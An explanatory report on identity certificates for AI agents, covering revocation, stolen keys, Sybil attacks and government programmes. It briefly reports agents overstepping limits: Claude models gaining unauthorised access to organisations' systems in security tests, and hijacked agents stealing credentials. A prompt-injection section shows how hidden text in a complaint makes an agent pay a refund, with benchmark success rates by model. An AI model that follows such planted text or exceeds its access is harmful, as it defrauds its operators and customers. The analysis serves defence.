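A misbehaving agent's signatures need different treatment, because the agent really did sign. Ihsanullah specifies that revocation does not repudiate an agent's earlier actions or end anyone's responsibility for them. Otherwise, Acme could escape a bad contract by revoking the agent that signed it.

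DNSid records retirement and revocation as separate events, and both are permanent. However, "cessationOfOperation" is a permitted reason for revocation, so Acme could use either one to shut down an agent. If Acme revokes an agent it should have retired, a customer might distrust the agent's good work. GoDaddy's *Revocation*, the instructions for its ANS service, lists seven reasons for revocation, but none covers an honest mistake by the issuer.

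The stated reason for a revocation can be unreliable too. About half of web revocations give no reason, according to Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025), and some of these probably involve security problems that the owner didn't want to disclose. DNSid requires a reason, but Acme chooses it and could give "superseded" to avoid the embarrassment of admitting "keyCompromise".

### What went wrong on the web

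A certificate authority can publish a *revocation list*, a signed file containing the serial number of every certificate it has withdrawn. The browser downloads the file and looks for the serial number of the certificate it is checking. Alternatively, the browser can make a *live status query* by sending the number to the authority, which returns a signed answer. The usual protocol is OCSP, the Online Certificate Status Protocol.

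A live query gives fresher information, but sometimes no answer arrives. If browsers rejected every certificate they couldn't check, a failure at one authority would block thousands of working websites. Rejection would also cause trouble on the many hotel networks that block everything except the login page, including these queries, until the guest logs in. Browsers therefore accepted the certificate when the query failed, a policy known as *soft-fail*.

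An attacker who can intercept a connection to a bank can usually block the status query too. ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), a post by the Chrome engineer Adam Langley, compares soft-fail to a seat belt that snaps in a crash. The queries also took about 300 milliseconds at the median and revealed to the authority which sites people visited. Even a successful answer could be out of date, because it typically stayed valid for a few days (ImperialViolet, 2014).

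Langley announced that Chrome would stop making most live queries and instead receive a short list of important revocations through its update system. An attacker can defeat this only by blocking updates continuously from the moment of revocation, which is harder than blocking one query during an attack. But the plan relied on authorities to separate urgent revocations from routine ones, and Langley conceded on his blog, ImperialViolet, in 2014 that they mostly hadn't. By 2025 Chrome's list held about 35,000 of 4 million revocations, according to Mozilla, which makes the rival browser Firefox.

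The weakness became urgent in April 2014, when researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a software bug that could leak websites' private keys. Owners revoked many certificates, but Netcraft's *Certificate revocation* pointed out that no major browser, by default, rejected a certificate whose revocation status it hadn't checked. An attacker who blocked the live query could therefore keep using a revoked certificate.

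Engineers also tried *stapling*, in which the website fetches its own signed status and sends it with the certificate. An owner could mark a certificate so that browsers would refuse it without a stapled status. Let's Encrypt, a large certificate authority that issues free certificates, reports in *Ending OCSP Support in 2025* that this mark never gained wide browser support, and that popular web servers implemented stapling in ways that risked taking sites offline.

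The web has since moved away from live queries. In August 2023 the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on rules, voted to make OCSP optional and revocation lists compulsory, according to Feisty Duck's *The Slow Death of OCSP*. Let's Encrypt switched off its OCSP service on 6 August 2025, mainly because a government could have forced it to record who visited which site. Google Trust Services postponed its removal of OCSP to May 2026 because some customers still depended on it (*October 2025*, 2025).

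All the web's revocation lists together take up about 300 megabytes, too much for every browser to download each day. Firefox now downloads a compressed version, which averages 300 kilobytes a day and covers every revoked certificate in the public logs. It updates this file every 12 hours and checks certificates on the user's computer, so no certificate authority learns which sites the user visits.

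### Letting certificates expire sooner

The CA/Browser Forum has also decided to rely more on expiry. Its *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) passed with 25 issuers in favour, none against and five abstaining, and all four browser makers voted for it. Under the timetable in Helme's *Shorter certificates are coming*, the maximum lifetime of a web certificate fell from 398 days to 200 in March 2026, and it will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029.

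The argument for short-lived certificates is that revocation needs several parties to act, and some of them don't. Certificate authorities must revoke certain certificates within 24 hours, but the CA/Browser Forum acknowledges that they don't always do so, even when everyone knows which certificates are affected. Expiry needs no message, because browsers already check the date. Let's Encrypt offers certificates that last six days. According to heise online's *Let's Encrypt*, these contain no address where a browser could get a revocation list or check the certificate's status live, so someone who steals the key can keep using it until the certificate expires.

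Agents can renew credentials far more often than that. With SPIFFE's hourly certificates, an issuer can cut off a program by refusing the next renewal. Hourly expiry wouldn't suit a birth certificate, which has to last as long as the agent. Acme could keep the birth certificate as a permanent record and have the agent use it to obtain hourly credentials for everyday work. Revoking the permanent certificate would stop the next renewal. But if the issuer's server went down, all of Acme's agents would lose access within the hour.

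### Status lists and pushed warnings

The verifiable credentials described earlier can use a *credential status list*, which W3C has standardised. It works in three steps:

1. The issuer gives each credential a position in a long string of zeros, say position 41,207, and writes the position and the list's address into the credential.
2. To revoke the credential, the issuer changes the zero at that position to a one and signs the new list.
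3. The verifier downloads the list, checks the signature and looks at position 41,207.

The standard requires the list to have at least 131,072 positions, which take up 16 kilobytes before compression. The issuer can see that Beacon downloaded the list, but not which credential it was checking. Beacon may store a copy to save time, but then it won't learn of a new revocation until it downloads the list again. An issuer can also keep a list of suspensions, which it can reverse.

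With all these methods, the verifier has to check whether a certificate has been revoked. The OpenID Foundation's *Continuous Access Evaluation Profile* (CAEP) lets the issuer notify the verifier instead. Acme and Beacon first agree on a channel for signed messages. If Acme's security team cuts off the billing agent, Acme's system sends Beacon a message that the agent's session is over. Beacon's system checks the signature, confirms receipt and closes the session. This can take seconds, and it can end a session that is already open, which a check at login can't.

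But Acme can warn only the companies with which it has set up a channel. A supplier that first heard from the agent yesterday won't get the message. An attacker might also block the channel, so Beacon should request test messages and treat a long silence as a fault.

### When a thief holds the agent's key

Timely revocation is a common weakness in agent identity schemes, according to the rival DNSSEC draft in the IETF's archive. DNSid does have a procedure. If Acme finds out about the stolen key, it can respond as follows:

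1. Acme changes the agent's status page from "active" to "revoked" and adds the time and reason.
2. Acme signs a revocation event with its own key and enters it in the lifecycle log.
3. Acme can also delete the agent's DNS record.

DNS servers keep copies of a record for a set time, 300 seconds in Ihsanullah's example. That short lifetime helps only if Acme takes the third step, because the record mostly contains links and a revocation alone doesn't have to change it. Ihsanullah warns verifiers not to treat DNS as a real-time source.

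Giving the agent a new key may not shut out the thief, because DNSid requires each key change to be signed with the agent's previous key, not Acme's own. The thief could therefore use the stolen key to sign a change to a key that only the thief has. If the thief also controlled the agent's server, the new key could appear there too, and the change would look to customers like routine maintenance. The genuine agent could sign its own change if it still had the old key, but the draft has no rule for choosing between two competing changes.

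Revocation is therefore Acme's reliable remedy. The thief can't prevent it, because a revocation event needs Acme's signature and the thief has only the agent's key. But a revoked agent can never become active again, so Acme has to register a new one with an empty history. If the old agent had five years of good references, the thief can force Acme to give them up.

It could be worse if someone stole Acme's own key. The thief could sign valid revocation events for every agent Acme had registered with that key, and the draft includes no way for Acme to reverse them.

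Revoking a contractor's agent, such as the payroll agent that Acme answers for, is harder because its DNS record and status page are both on the contractor's domain. If the contractor refuses to cooperate, or a thief controls its server, the page can still list the agent as active after Acme has entered the revocation in the log. Ihsanullah advises verifiers to treat such a page as second-hand information and permits them to insist that the page and the log agree, but the ordinary live check doesn't require this. Acme could make the agent's record fail by removing its own public key from acme-corp.example, but every other record that points to that key would fail too.

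DNSid formally rules out soft-fail, but a company can still choose to deal with an agent whose status page doesn't load, as long as it keeps that decision separate from the DNSid result. Experience with the web suggests that many companies would deal with such agents if refusing cost them sales.

### How much harm gets through

A revocation takes effect only after somebody notices the problem, somebody decides to act and the news reaches the verifier. If the agent works at a steady rate, then:

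harmful requests = request rate × (detection time + decision time + propagation time)

Suppose a hijacked agent sends 2 harmful requests a second, Acme takes 10 minutes to notice and 5 minutes to decide, and a verifier stores the agent's status for 5 minutes:

2 × (10 + 5 + 5) × 60 = 2,400 requests

If the agent has a one-hour token that nobody rechecks, and it received the token just before the revocation, the figure is much higher:

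2 × (10 + 5 + 60) × 60 = 9,000 requests

These figures are illustrative, as are the others in the table, which uses the same rate and the same times for detection and decision.

| How the verifier learns of the revocation | Longest delay | Most harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Instant warning | None | 1,800 |
| Status stored for 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 2,400 |
| One-hour token, never rechecked | 1 hour | 9,000 |
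| List updated every 12 hours | 12 hours | 88,200 |
| Six-day certificate, never rechecked | 6 days | 1,038,600 |

If news of the revocation takes five minutes to spread, three quarters of the harm happens before Acme decides to revoke. Spreading the news instantly would prevent 600 requests, while noticing the problem in 2 minutes instead of 10 would prevent 960. With an hourly token, the delay in spreading the news matters most. A verifier can also limit the request rate. If it accepts only one request every ten seconds, the total in the five-minute case falls from 2,400 to 120.

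The formula is less useful when a single request, such as a mistaken transfer of $345 million, can do most of the damage. It also depends on somebody noticing the problem in time. OpenAI did not trace the Hugging Face attack to its agents until a week after the attack ended, so even an instant revocation would have come too late.

### Who may revoke?

Under DNSid, only the responsible party can revoke an agent's certificate. This prevents competitors from revoking the certificates of Acme's agents, but it doesn't help when the responsible party is dishonest. The fraudster at acme-billing.example will not revoke its own agent's certificate, so Beacon's best hope is that the domain's registrar will suspend the domain.

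ANS gives outsiders a larger role. In Courtney and colleagues' design, the operator can revoke its agent with a signed request, but the registration authority must also revoke it when control of the domain changes. Before acting, the authority needs reports from several monitoring services and must check each report itself. The draft sets a target of 5 minutes for a revocation to appear in the certificate lists, but monitors have up to 24 hours to notice a change in the DNS records.

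Under these rules, an attacker who took over Acme's domain for an afternoon could register an agent there, and the authority would then have to revoke Acme's genuine registration permanently.

*Neuro-Symbolic Participation Governance for Verifiable AI Agents in Open Digital Twin Ecosystems* (Li, Cai and Bai, 2026) describes a blockchain register of medical agents that gives authorised issuers, such as hospitals, the power to revoke. The register checks an agent's status each time the agent asks for access or adds an entry to the record of its work. A revocation takes effect after about one new block, or roughly 12 seconds on Ethereum, plus the time needed to include the next transaction. Removing an issuer from the register immediately disables every agent it approved. That would contain a dishonest issuer, but it would also cut off honest hospitals' agents, much as DigiNotar's removal hurt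 customers with legitimate certificates. It is unclear from the paper's printed code whether one hospital could suspend another's agent.

If Lena, the principal, changes her mind about Lisbon, she should be able to cancel her permission without revoking the booking agent's certificate, which hundreds of other travellers depend on. Ratify, a delegation protocol, lets a principal sign her own revocation list, which expires after an hour so that verifiers have to fetch a new one. The airline can also refuse the agent, even if its certificate is valid.

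### Copies and helpers

Revocation applies to an identifier or a key, which several programs may share. If a customer hijacks one of Acme's forty support agents and all forty use the same certificate, revoking it also stops the other thirty-nine. Acme could avoid this by giving each copy its own credential that expires after an hour, under the shared name, and then refusing to renew the hijacked copy's.

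Revocation can also affect too few programs. A thief's copy that uses the stolen key loses access along with the original, but a copy registered under another domain with a new key keeps it. Nothing in DNSid would connect the two certificates, even if the two agents' files were identical.

ANS can revoke one version of an agent and leave the others active, which is useful if Acme discovers a bug in version 1.0.1. But all versions share the same web certificate, so a customer that makes only the "bronze" check won't notice the revocation. It's unclear how soon an outdated version loses its certificate. GoDaddy's *Why the agent economy needs a digital passport* describes automatic revocation 24 to 72 hours after a new version goes live, while Courtney and colleagues leave the timing to the operator. Three days is reasonable for moving customers to an improved version, but far too long if the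 old version has a bug that makes it pay refunds twice.

Many unused identities probably never get revoked. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million non-human identities in companies, which found 144 for every human one. At that ratio, a firm with 500 employees would have 72,000 to track. Credentials that expire automatically are the only practical safeguard against forgotten agents on that scale.

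Whether a helper agent loses its authority along with its parent depends on what it presents. If it uses its parent's key, it loses its authority too. If it has its own certificate, someone has to revoke that separately. If it has a token that lists the whole chain of delegation, the verifier can check every link, as Ratify requires, and reject the helper if a link further up has been revoked. DNSid has an optional log entry for delegation with an expiry date, but the draft doesn't cancel the delegation when the parent loses its certificate.

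Cancelling every helper isn't always right. If the travel company retires Lena's booking agent as planned, the payment agent could reasonably finish paying for her flight. If a thief had the booking agent's key, the airline should reject everything the agent delegated after the theft. Stopping suddenly can also leave a job half done, with Lena's flight paid for but no hotel booked. The airline therefore needs to know which agent was revoked, why, and when the trouble began.

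### Appealing against a mistake

Acme could lose its certificate because of a typing error, a false alarm or an attacker's trick. Revocation is permanent in both DNSid and ANS, and the ANS draft has no rules for disputes. If Acme registered again under DNSid, it would have a short history, and customers who treat that as a warning sign would trust it less because of somebody else's mistake.

A temporary suspension would make mistakes less harmful. Acme or an issuer could block the agent immediately, investigate, and then restore or revoke it. In the earlier example, suspending the agent when the alarm went off would remove the five minutes of decision time and prevent 600 harmful requests. Li and colleagues include a suspended state in their register. GoDaddy's service accepts "CERTIFICATE_HOLD" as a reason, which normally means a temporary block, but it has no "suspended" status, so an agent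 on hold presumably appears as revoked.

Automatic suspension would still need a quick appeal. If a platform runs 10,000 agents and its alarm flags one healthy agent in a thousand each day, it would suspend ten healthy agents daily, some in the middle of a customer's purchase. At a minimum, the operator should receive the reason and the evidence, and somebody other than the person who ordered the suspension should review it. If the appeal succeeds, the agent should get its old identifier and history back.

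### A revoked agent keeps running

Revocation changes how other people's computers respond to an agent, but it doesn't stop the program. Acme's agent can keep using any service that doesn't check certificates. It can also use passwords and API keys it has already obtained, and perhaps a connection it opened before the revocation. In the Hugging Face attack, revoking a certificate would not have disabled the credentials the agents stole or the accounts they created.

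To stop the agent, Acme has to shut down its process, cancel its passwords and payment cards, and close its open connections. If the agent runs on a rented model, Acme or the model provider can also cut off its access. An agent that runs a downloaded model on somebody else's machine has no provider that can do this, and the machine's owner may be the person who started the agent.

If a thief has copied the agent's key, shutting down the agent won't stop the thief's program, which runs elsewhere, so Acme also has to revoke the certificate. Services will then reject that certificate, so Acme will need another agent or a person to finish or reverse whatever the old agent had started.

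## How can a valid certificate mislead?

Suppose the payment company receives a refund request from Acme's support agent, and every check succeeds. The signature is valid, the log is in order, the status page lists the agent as active, the hardware reports the expected software, and the agent's token covers refunds. The request could still be for a refund that nobody at Acme wanted.

### An agent that follows the wrong text

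A language model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, and it can mistake one for the other. A customer could write in a complaint, perhaps in white text on a white background, that a manager has approved a $200 refund to a given account. If Acme's agent treats this as an instruction, it pays the refund. This attack is called *prompt injection*. NIST, the US standards agency, uses the term "agent hijacking" when the attacker hides the instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email, a website or a code repository.

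The hijacking leaves all the earlier evidence intact. The agent's software holds the private key and signs this request like any other. The hash covers the model's files and Acme's instructions, and the attacker has changed neither. The attestation is still accurate because the machine loaded the right software. Even a proof that a particular model wrote the request remains valid, because that model did write it. Otsuka and colleagues call this "puppeteering" and give the example of a hijacked agent that copies sensitive data out of a database, while a zero-knowledge proof correctly confirms that the agent had permission to open the database.

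The risk depends heavily on the model. In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026) reports results from a benchmark by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for weaknesses. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives the figure for Opus 4.8.

| Model | Developer | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
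|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

A single attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If every attempt had the same independent chance, at least one of 15 would succeed about 38% of the time, nearly twice the measured rate for 15 attempts. Some situations are therefore probably much easier to exploit than others, and an attacker who finds an easy one can keep using it.

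In December 2026 Gray Swan opened a public record of such tests, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the best result, and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the worst. Opus 5's July figure was better than Argon's, so the two sets of results may come from different versions of the test.

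The payment company usually can't tell where in this range Acme's agent falls, because a DNSid record doesn't name the model or describe its protective software, which can matter just as much. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Opus 4.8 in a web browser succeeded 31.5% of the time without Anthropic's added safeguards and 0.5% with them. For Opus 5, The Decoder reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. That is a very good result, but if 2% of all such scenarios were vulnerable, a random sample of 129 would include none of them about 7% of the time.

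People who invent new attacks test an agent harder than a fixed benchmark does. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a public competition in which participants made 272,000 attempts to hijack agents without the user noticing. The agents were built on 13 leading models, and every model was vulnerable, with attack success rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. At 0.5%, an attacker who sent 1,000 hostile emails could expect five to work.

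An agent that resists hijacking by strangers can also do harm if its owner, such as a fraudster, tells it to. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did at least about as well as Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. But without Anthropic's production safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

### Borrowed and rented identities

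An agent's owner can let someone else use the agent's key, who will then pass Beacon's challenge. Locking the key inside a chip prevents copying but not this, since the owner can have the chip sign whatever a paying customer sends. Beacon would receive a valid signature from a well-known agent on a message the customer wrote.

Large platforms legitimately do something similar when one agent serves millions of people under one name. According to DataDome's *The AI Agent Identity Crisis*, attackers have used ChatGPT's infrastructure to try to slip commands into a website's database, and Meta's web crawler to look for security holes. DataDome gives few details of these cases. If they happened as described, a signature on the requests would have correctly identified OpenAI or Meta, and might have made the website's operators less suspicious.

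An owner can also sell an identity. A billing agent with five clean years in its lifecycle log is worth more to a fraudster than a new one. A buyer who obtained the domain and both private keys could continue the log without recording any change of owner. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) cites two economic models of this kind of trade in names, both by Steven Tadelis. In one, skilled traders sell their names to less skilled ones, which makes a good name less informative but not worthless. In the other, an owner who plans to leave still has a reason to behave well until the end, because the name can be sold.

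### One owner with a thousand certificates

Suppose an online marketplace ranks suppliers by reviews from purchasing agents. One supplier creates 1,000 agents, gives each a valid certificate and has them all praise its bolts. This is a Sybil attack, in which one actor poses as many. Each identifier is unique and each certificate correctly names a responsible party, but the marketplace has counted one opinion 1,000 times. Otsuka and colleagues point out that people need to recruit accomplices to rig a vote, whereas an agent's owner needs only more computing power.

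New names are very cheap under DNSid because subdomains are free, and a supplier that wants to hide the connection between its names can buy separate domains. Friedman and Resnick studied a closely related problem, in which people drop a name with a bad history and return under a new one. They had human users of sites like eBay in mind, but their argument doesn't depend on who the traders are.

In their model, a large group of traders meets in random pairs in every round. If both deal honestly, each gains 1. If one cheats, the cheater gains 2 and the other trader loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. Everyone can see the full history of every name.

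When nobody can change names, traders can easily sustain honesty by punishing anyone who cheated in the previous round. If they can change names freely, a cheater can take a new one and look exactly like an honest newcomer. The others can discourage this only by making it unpleasant to be new. In the arrangement Friedman and Resnick call "paying your dues," established traders cheat newcomers some of the time, and newcomers put up with it.

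The payoffs determine how much mistreatment is necessary. Suppose newcomers replace the 10% of traders who leave after each round, and an established trader cheats a newcomer with probability q.

- Cheating an honest partner brings in 2 instead of 1, so the temptation is worth 1.
- A newcomer meets an established trader 90% of the time and, if cheated, loses 1 instead of gaining 1. The expected cost is 0.9 × 2q = 1.8q.
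- An established trader meets a newcomer 10% of the time and gains an extra 1 by cheating. Giving up this position costs another 0.1q.
- A cheat has a 90% chance of still being there in the next round to bear these costs.

Cheating stops being worthwhile when

0.9 × (1.8q + 0.1q) ≥ 1, so q ≥ 0.58.

Established traders therefore have to cheat newcomers in about 58% of their meetings. This reduces the average gain per trader from 1 to about 0.95 a round, and the newcomers bear the loss, although most have done nothing wrong.

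Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large group whose members occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does noticeably better than distrusting every newcomer. If nobody made mistakes, a gentler rule would work, such as distrusting newcomers only after a round in which somebody cheated. But if 10,000 traders each cheat by mistake once in 1,000 rounds, about ten do so in every round, and the distrust never ends.

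This puts Acme at a disadvantage if it has to register a new billing agent after a theft, because in the model the dues apply again even to traders who lose their names by accident. In practice the dues can be mild. Friedman and Resnick mention eBay sellers who waited for a new buyer's cheque to clear before sending the goods. Beacon could similarly ask for payment in advance from an agent whose log is two days old.

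A supplier with 1,000 agents might avoid even these dues. The model pairs traders at random, so nobody can choose to trade with themselves, but in an open market the supplier's agents could buy from each other for a month and all acquire spotless histories. Beacon should therefore count only dealings with parties it has reason to think are independent.

Charging for each identity helps prevent some of these attacks. If the marketplace accepts only one review per domain and a domain costs $10 a year, 1,000 false reviews cost $10,000, which may be more than they are worth. But $10 won't deter somebody who plans to send one false invoice for $18,400.

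Raising the fee enough to deter wealthy traders from cheating can keep poor traders from joining. In Friedman and Resnick's example, a poor trader feels the full cost of a fee while a wealthy one feels only 1% of it, so the fee has to be at least 100 to offset a wealthy trader's temptation to cheat, which is worth 1. But a poor trader who stays for ten rounds on average can expect to earn at most 10, and so won't join. Fees would be particularly awkward for agents that exist for only an hour, since they have little time to earn the money back.

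Friedman and Resnick propose a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. A trusted intermediary gives each person a single certificate for a particular market, and the other participants distrust anyone without one. A *blind signature* can keep the person anonymous. It works like a sealed envelope containing a letter and a sheet of carbon paper. The intermediary checks who sent the envelope and signs the outside, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the letter, which contains a name the intermediary never sees.

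This would have to apply to the owners of agents, because Acme can have good reasons to run forty copies of one program. The marketplace would then count one review per owner. This works fairly well if the owners are people, although a person can still lend out their certificate. Companies are harder, because one person can set up fifty of them.

### Names that only look right

Some lookalike names are harder to spot than acme-billing.example. For example, acme-corp.example.invoices.example begins with Acme's real domain but belongs to whoever owns invoices.example, because the right-hand end of a domain name determines who controls it. Some letters from different alphabets look identical on a screen. In 2017 the researcher Xudong Zheng registered a domain in Cyrillic letters that several browsers displayed as apple.com, and it had a valid web certificate.

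None of this affects ordinary software that compares two names character by character. The risk arises earlier, when a person or a language model decides which name to expect. An agent that reads "please send payment to our billing agent at acme-billing.example" may check the certificate for that name and find it valid, even if the name doesn't belong to Acme. Beacon's software should therefore take the expected name from the contract with Acme.

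### When nobody checks

A verifier can also be misled because it never checks. The earlier figure, that roughly 80% of websites let spoofed agents through, comes from DataDome's own test. DataDome sent requests to 698,214 websites with a line of text identifying the visitor as ChatGPT-User, the name OpenAI's software uses when it fetches a page for somebody. The websites could have discovered that the requests didn't come from OpenAI by checking them against the network addresses OpenAI publishes for its software. Still, 79.7% let the request through without blocking or challenging it, and 17.8% stopped it.

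DataDome's test doesn't establish its conclusion that nearly 80% of websites can't tell a real AI agent from an impostor, because many websites let anyone view their public pages and have no reason to check who is visiting. The 17.8% may not have detected the impostor either, since some websites block all bots, including genuine ones. DataDome doesn't report a comparison with an ordinary browser or with real requests from ChatGPT, which would have helped distinguish these cases. It also sells bot detection, so it benefits if the problem looks large.

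The test still shows that a company can publish the means to verify its agents while most websites don't use them in a way that affects the visitor. The same would be true of signed certificates. The harm occurs where a website gives known agents special treatment, such as higher request limits, based on the name alone. DataDome warns that attackers can exploit lists of known agents. Impersonation seems to be common. IT Brief New Zealand reports that DataDome observed 16.4 million requests falsely labeled as coming from Meta's crawler and 7.9 million falsely labeled as ChatGPT-User.

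### Watching what the agent does

Beacon can use a certificate to find out who answers for an agent, but not to predict what the agent will do. Even a reputable name offers limited reassurance. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during security tests. Anyone who had known the agents belonged to Anthropic would probably have trusted them more.

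DataDome and Otsuka and colleagues recommend monitoring behaviour as well as identity. Suspicious behaviour is sometimes obvious. DataDome describes traffic that appeared to come from ChatGPT users until one session opened 109 product pages in five seconds. But a hijacked support agent that pays one false refund looks much more like a normal agent.

Even a good monitor produces many false alarms when hijackings are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 chats involve a hijacked agent, and the monitor catches 95% of these but also flags 1% of the normal chats. It would raise 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so only about 9% of its alarms would be real. Otsuka and colleagues suggest linking such alarms to the credential check, so that a hijacked agent triggers revocation. With these error rates, pausing the refund for a person to review would be better.

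Many agents have no monitor. Gravitee's survey suggests that about half are unmonitored, although Otsuka and colleagues give the survey's 47% figure as the share that companies do monitor.

A *behavioural contract*, as Otsuka and colleagues describe it, is a formal list, set in advance, of things an agent must and must not do. The issuer attaches it to the agent's identity, and software enforces it while the agent runs. A violation can shut the agent down. A related approach places a checkpoint in front of each tool to compare every proposed action with a policy and block those that break it. Acme's policy could require the agent to look up the order first, refund no more than $200 and send the money only to the card used for the purchase.

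This would stop a hijacker who asked for $9,000 in one payment, whatever they had persuaded the model to believe. But the hijacker could get the same $9,000 by asking for fifty $180 refunds on genuine orders, each of which would satisfy the policy. A daily cap on the total would limit the loss, but it would also delay honest customers on a busy day. Otsuka and colleagues note more generally that an agent can pursue a harmful goal while obeying every rule in its contract. They add that the records of these checks are only as reliable as the machines that produce them. If Acme runs the checkpoint, the payment company has to trust Acme's records, so the payment company should also set its own limits.

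Reputation helps people predict future behaviour from past behaviour, and gives owners a reason to behave well. Friedman and Resnick cite two studies which found that negative comments lowered sellers' prices on eBay for at least some products, while the effect of positive comments was unclear. They also mention that eBay's founder had to urge users to leave negative comments, apparently because people feared getting one in return. An agent's reputation may also reflect a model that the owner has since replaced, and it doesn't deter a hijacker, who loses nothing when Acme's reputation suffers.

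A deposit is money the owner loses if the agent misbehaves. It excludes fewer honest owners than a fee because they get it back. With a $500 deposit and an interest rate of 5%, an honest owner loses $25 a year in interest, while somebody who wants 1,000 identities has to put up $500,000. But the deposit has to be large compared with what the agent could steal, and some small firms couldn't raise the money. Friedman and Resnick also note that a deposit, unlike a simple fee, needs a central authority to decide who has misbehaved.

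If Acme lost its deposit because its agent was hijacked, it would be paying for someone else's attack. But Acme chose the model and its safeguards, and the risk of losing $500 gives it a reason to choose better ones.

### Is the gap structural?

Otsuka and colleagues conclude that the gaps in agent identity are structural and that "more engineering effort alone will not close them". They are right about identity checks. A better signature wouldn't reveal that an agent had been hijacked, because a signature only shows which key was used. Similarly, a valid passport doesn't show that a traveller is honest, and border officers don't consider this a fault in the passport.

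The claim is less convincing about the risk as a whole. Schneier says that preventing prompt injection is impossible in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. Engineering brought the figure on Gray Swan's test down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, and engineered safeguards reduced browser attacks from 31.5% to 0.5%. Neither improvement removes the danger, but a payment company would lose noticeably less money.

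Otsuka and colleagues also group different kinds of problems together. Companies could agree on a common format for delegation chains without any scientific discovery. Sybil attacks are closer to a permanent problem, because Friedman and Resnick proved that free replacement names cause some harm. But their proof applies only while names are free to replace, and institutions can prevent free replacement by limiting each owner to one name.

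Intent is the most difficult item on the list. Otsuka and colleagues ask whether anyone could ever prove cryptographically that an agent intends what its principal wants, and no method in their survey comes close to doing so. Many verifiers don't need such a proof. Before refunding $180, the payment company needs to know that the order exists, that nobody has already refunded it, and that the money will go back to the card used for the purchase. It can check all three in its own records.

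## Should agents have to carry certificates?

Beacon can refuse any agent without a certificate. A government could go further and require every company to certify its agents, or require banks and other services to ask for certificates. By late 2026, governments had mostly published advice and plans, and none of the programmes below clearly required a private company to certify an agent.

| Programme | Position in late 2026 | Whom it binds |
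|---|---|---|
| NIST's agent identity project | Ten design principles; a practice guide is still to come | Nobody |
| AI Agent Standards Initiative (US) | Research, meetings and voluntary guidelines | Nobody |
| Identity service for US intelligence agencies | Pilot planned for autumn 2026 | At most the agencies themselves |
| Singapore's framework for AI agents | Version 1.5 | Nobody, though companies still answer for their agents under other laws |
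| Singapore's cybersecurity addendum | Final version | Nobody |
| China's standard on connecting agents | Announced, in seven parts | Depends on whether the standard is compulsory |
| Estonia's agent codes | Draft bill | Nobody, and registration would be optional |

### What governments have done

The American work began in February 2026 at the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), the part of NIST that builds example security systems from commercial products. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked companies which facts an agent's identity should include, whether those facts should change with each task, and whether to tie an identity to particular hardware. The proposed project would cover agents that a company runs on its own systems, such as one that manages staff calendars or deploys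 code. It may cover agents from untrusted outside sources later, so at first it wouldn't help Beacon with an invoice from a stranger.

More than 600 responses arrived, and in October *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) presented ten principles based on them. Each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, according to *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (Biometric Update, 2026). Its access should be minimal and temporary, and it should be unable to alter the record of its actions. The principles cover consumers' agents as well as companies' own. NIST acknowledges that existing standards don't yet meet all of the principles.

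The project was still at an early stage in November. Its web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, announced a summary of the comments on the concept paper and invited feedback on new material as it came out. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term a September executive order told federal agencies to use for AI.) *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) described the demonstration as planned. The finished guide will be voluntary, although contracts can make NIST's advice compulsory. The Pentagon's contracts, for instance, require American defence contractors to follow NIST's rules on protecting sensitive information.

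NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation runs a second programme. According to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the centre looks for gaps in existing standards and writes "voluntary guidelines" for industry, while NIST researches how agents can authenticate themselves.

The intelligence agencies control their own networks, so they could deny access to any agent without an identity. No government has that much control over access to the open internet. Breaking Defense reports that the US government has no identity system for agents that works across agencies, but that Doug Cossa's office is developing a common service.

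In January 2026, Singapore launched a framework for companies that use agents, as MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) announced. The framework recommends identity management to keep agents' actions traceable, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. A May revision added guidance on managing agents' identities, MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026) reports. The framework is voluntary, but companies remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

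In June the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore added advice on securing agents to its existing guidelines (*Securing Agentic AI*, 2026). The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that these measures are also voluntary and don't cover people who use AI for scams. They therefore wouldn't cover the fraudster at acme-billing.example.

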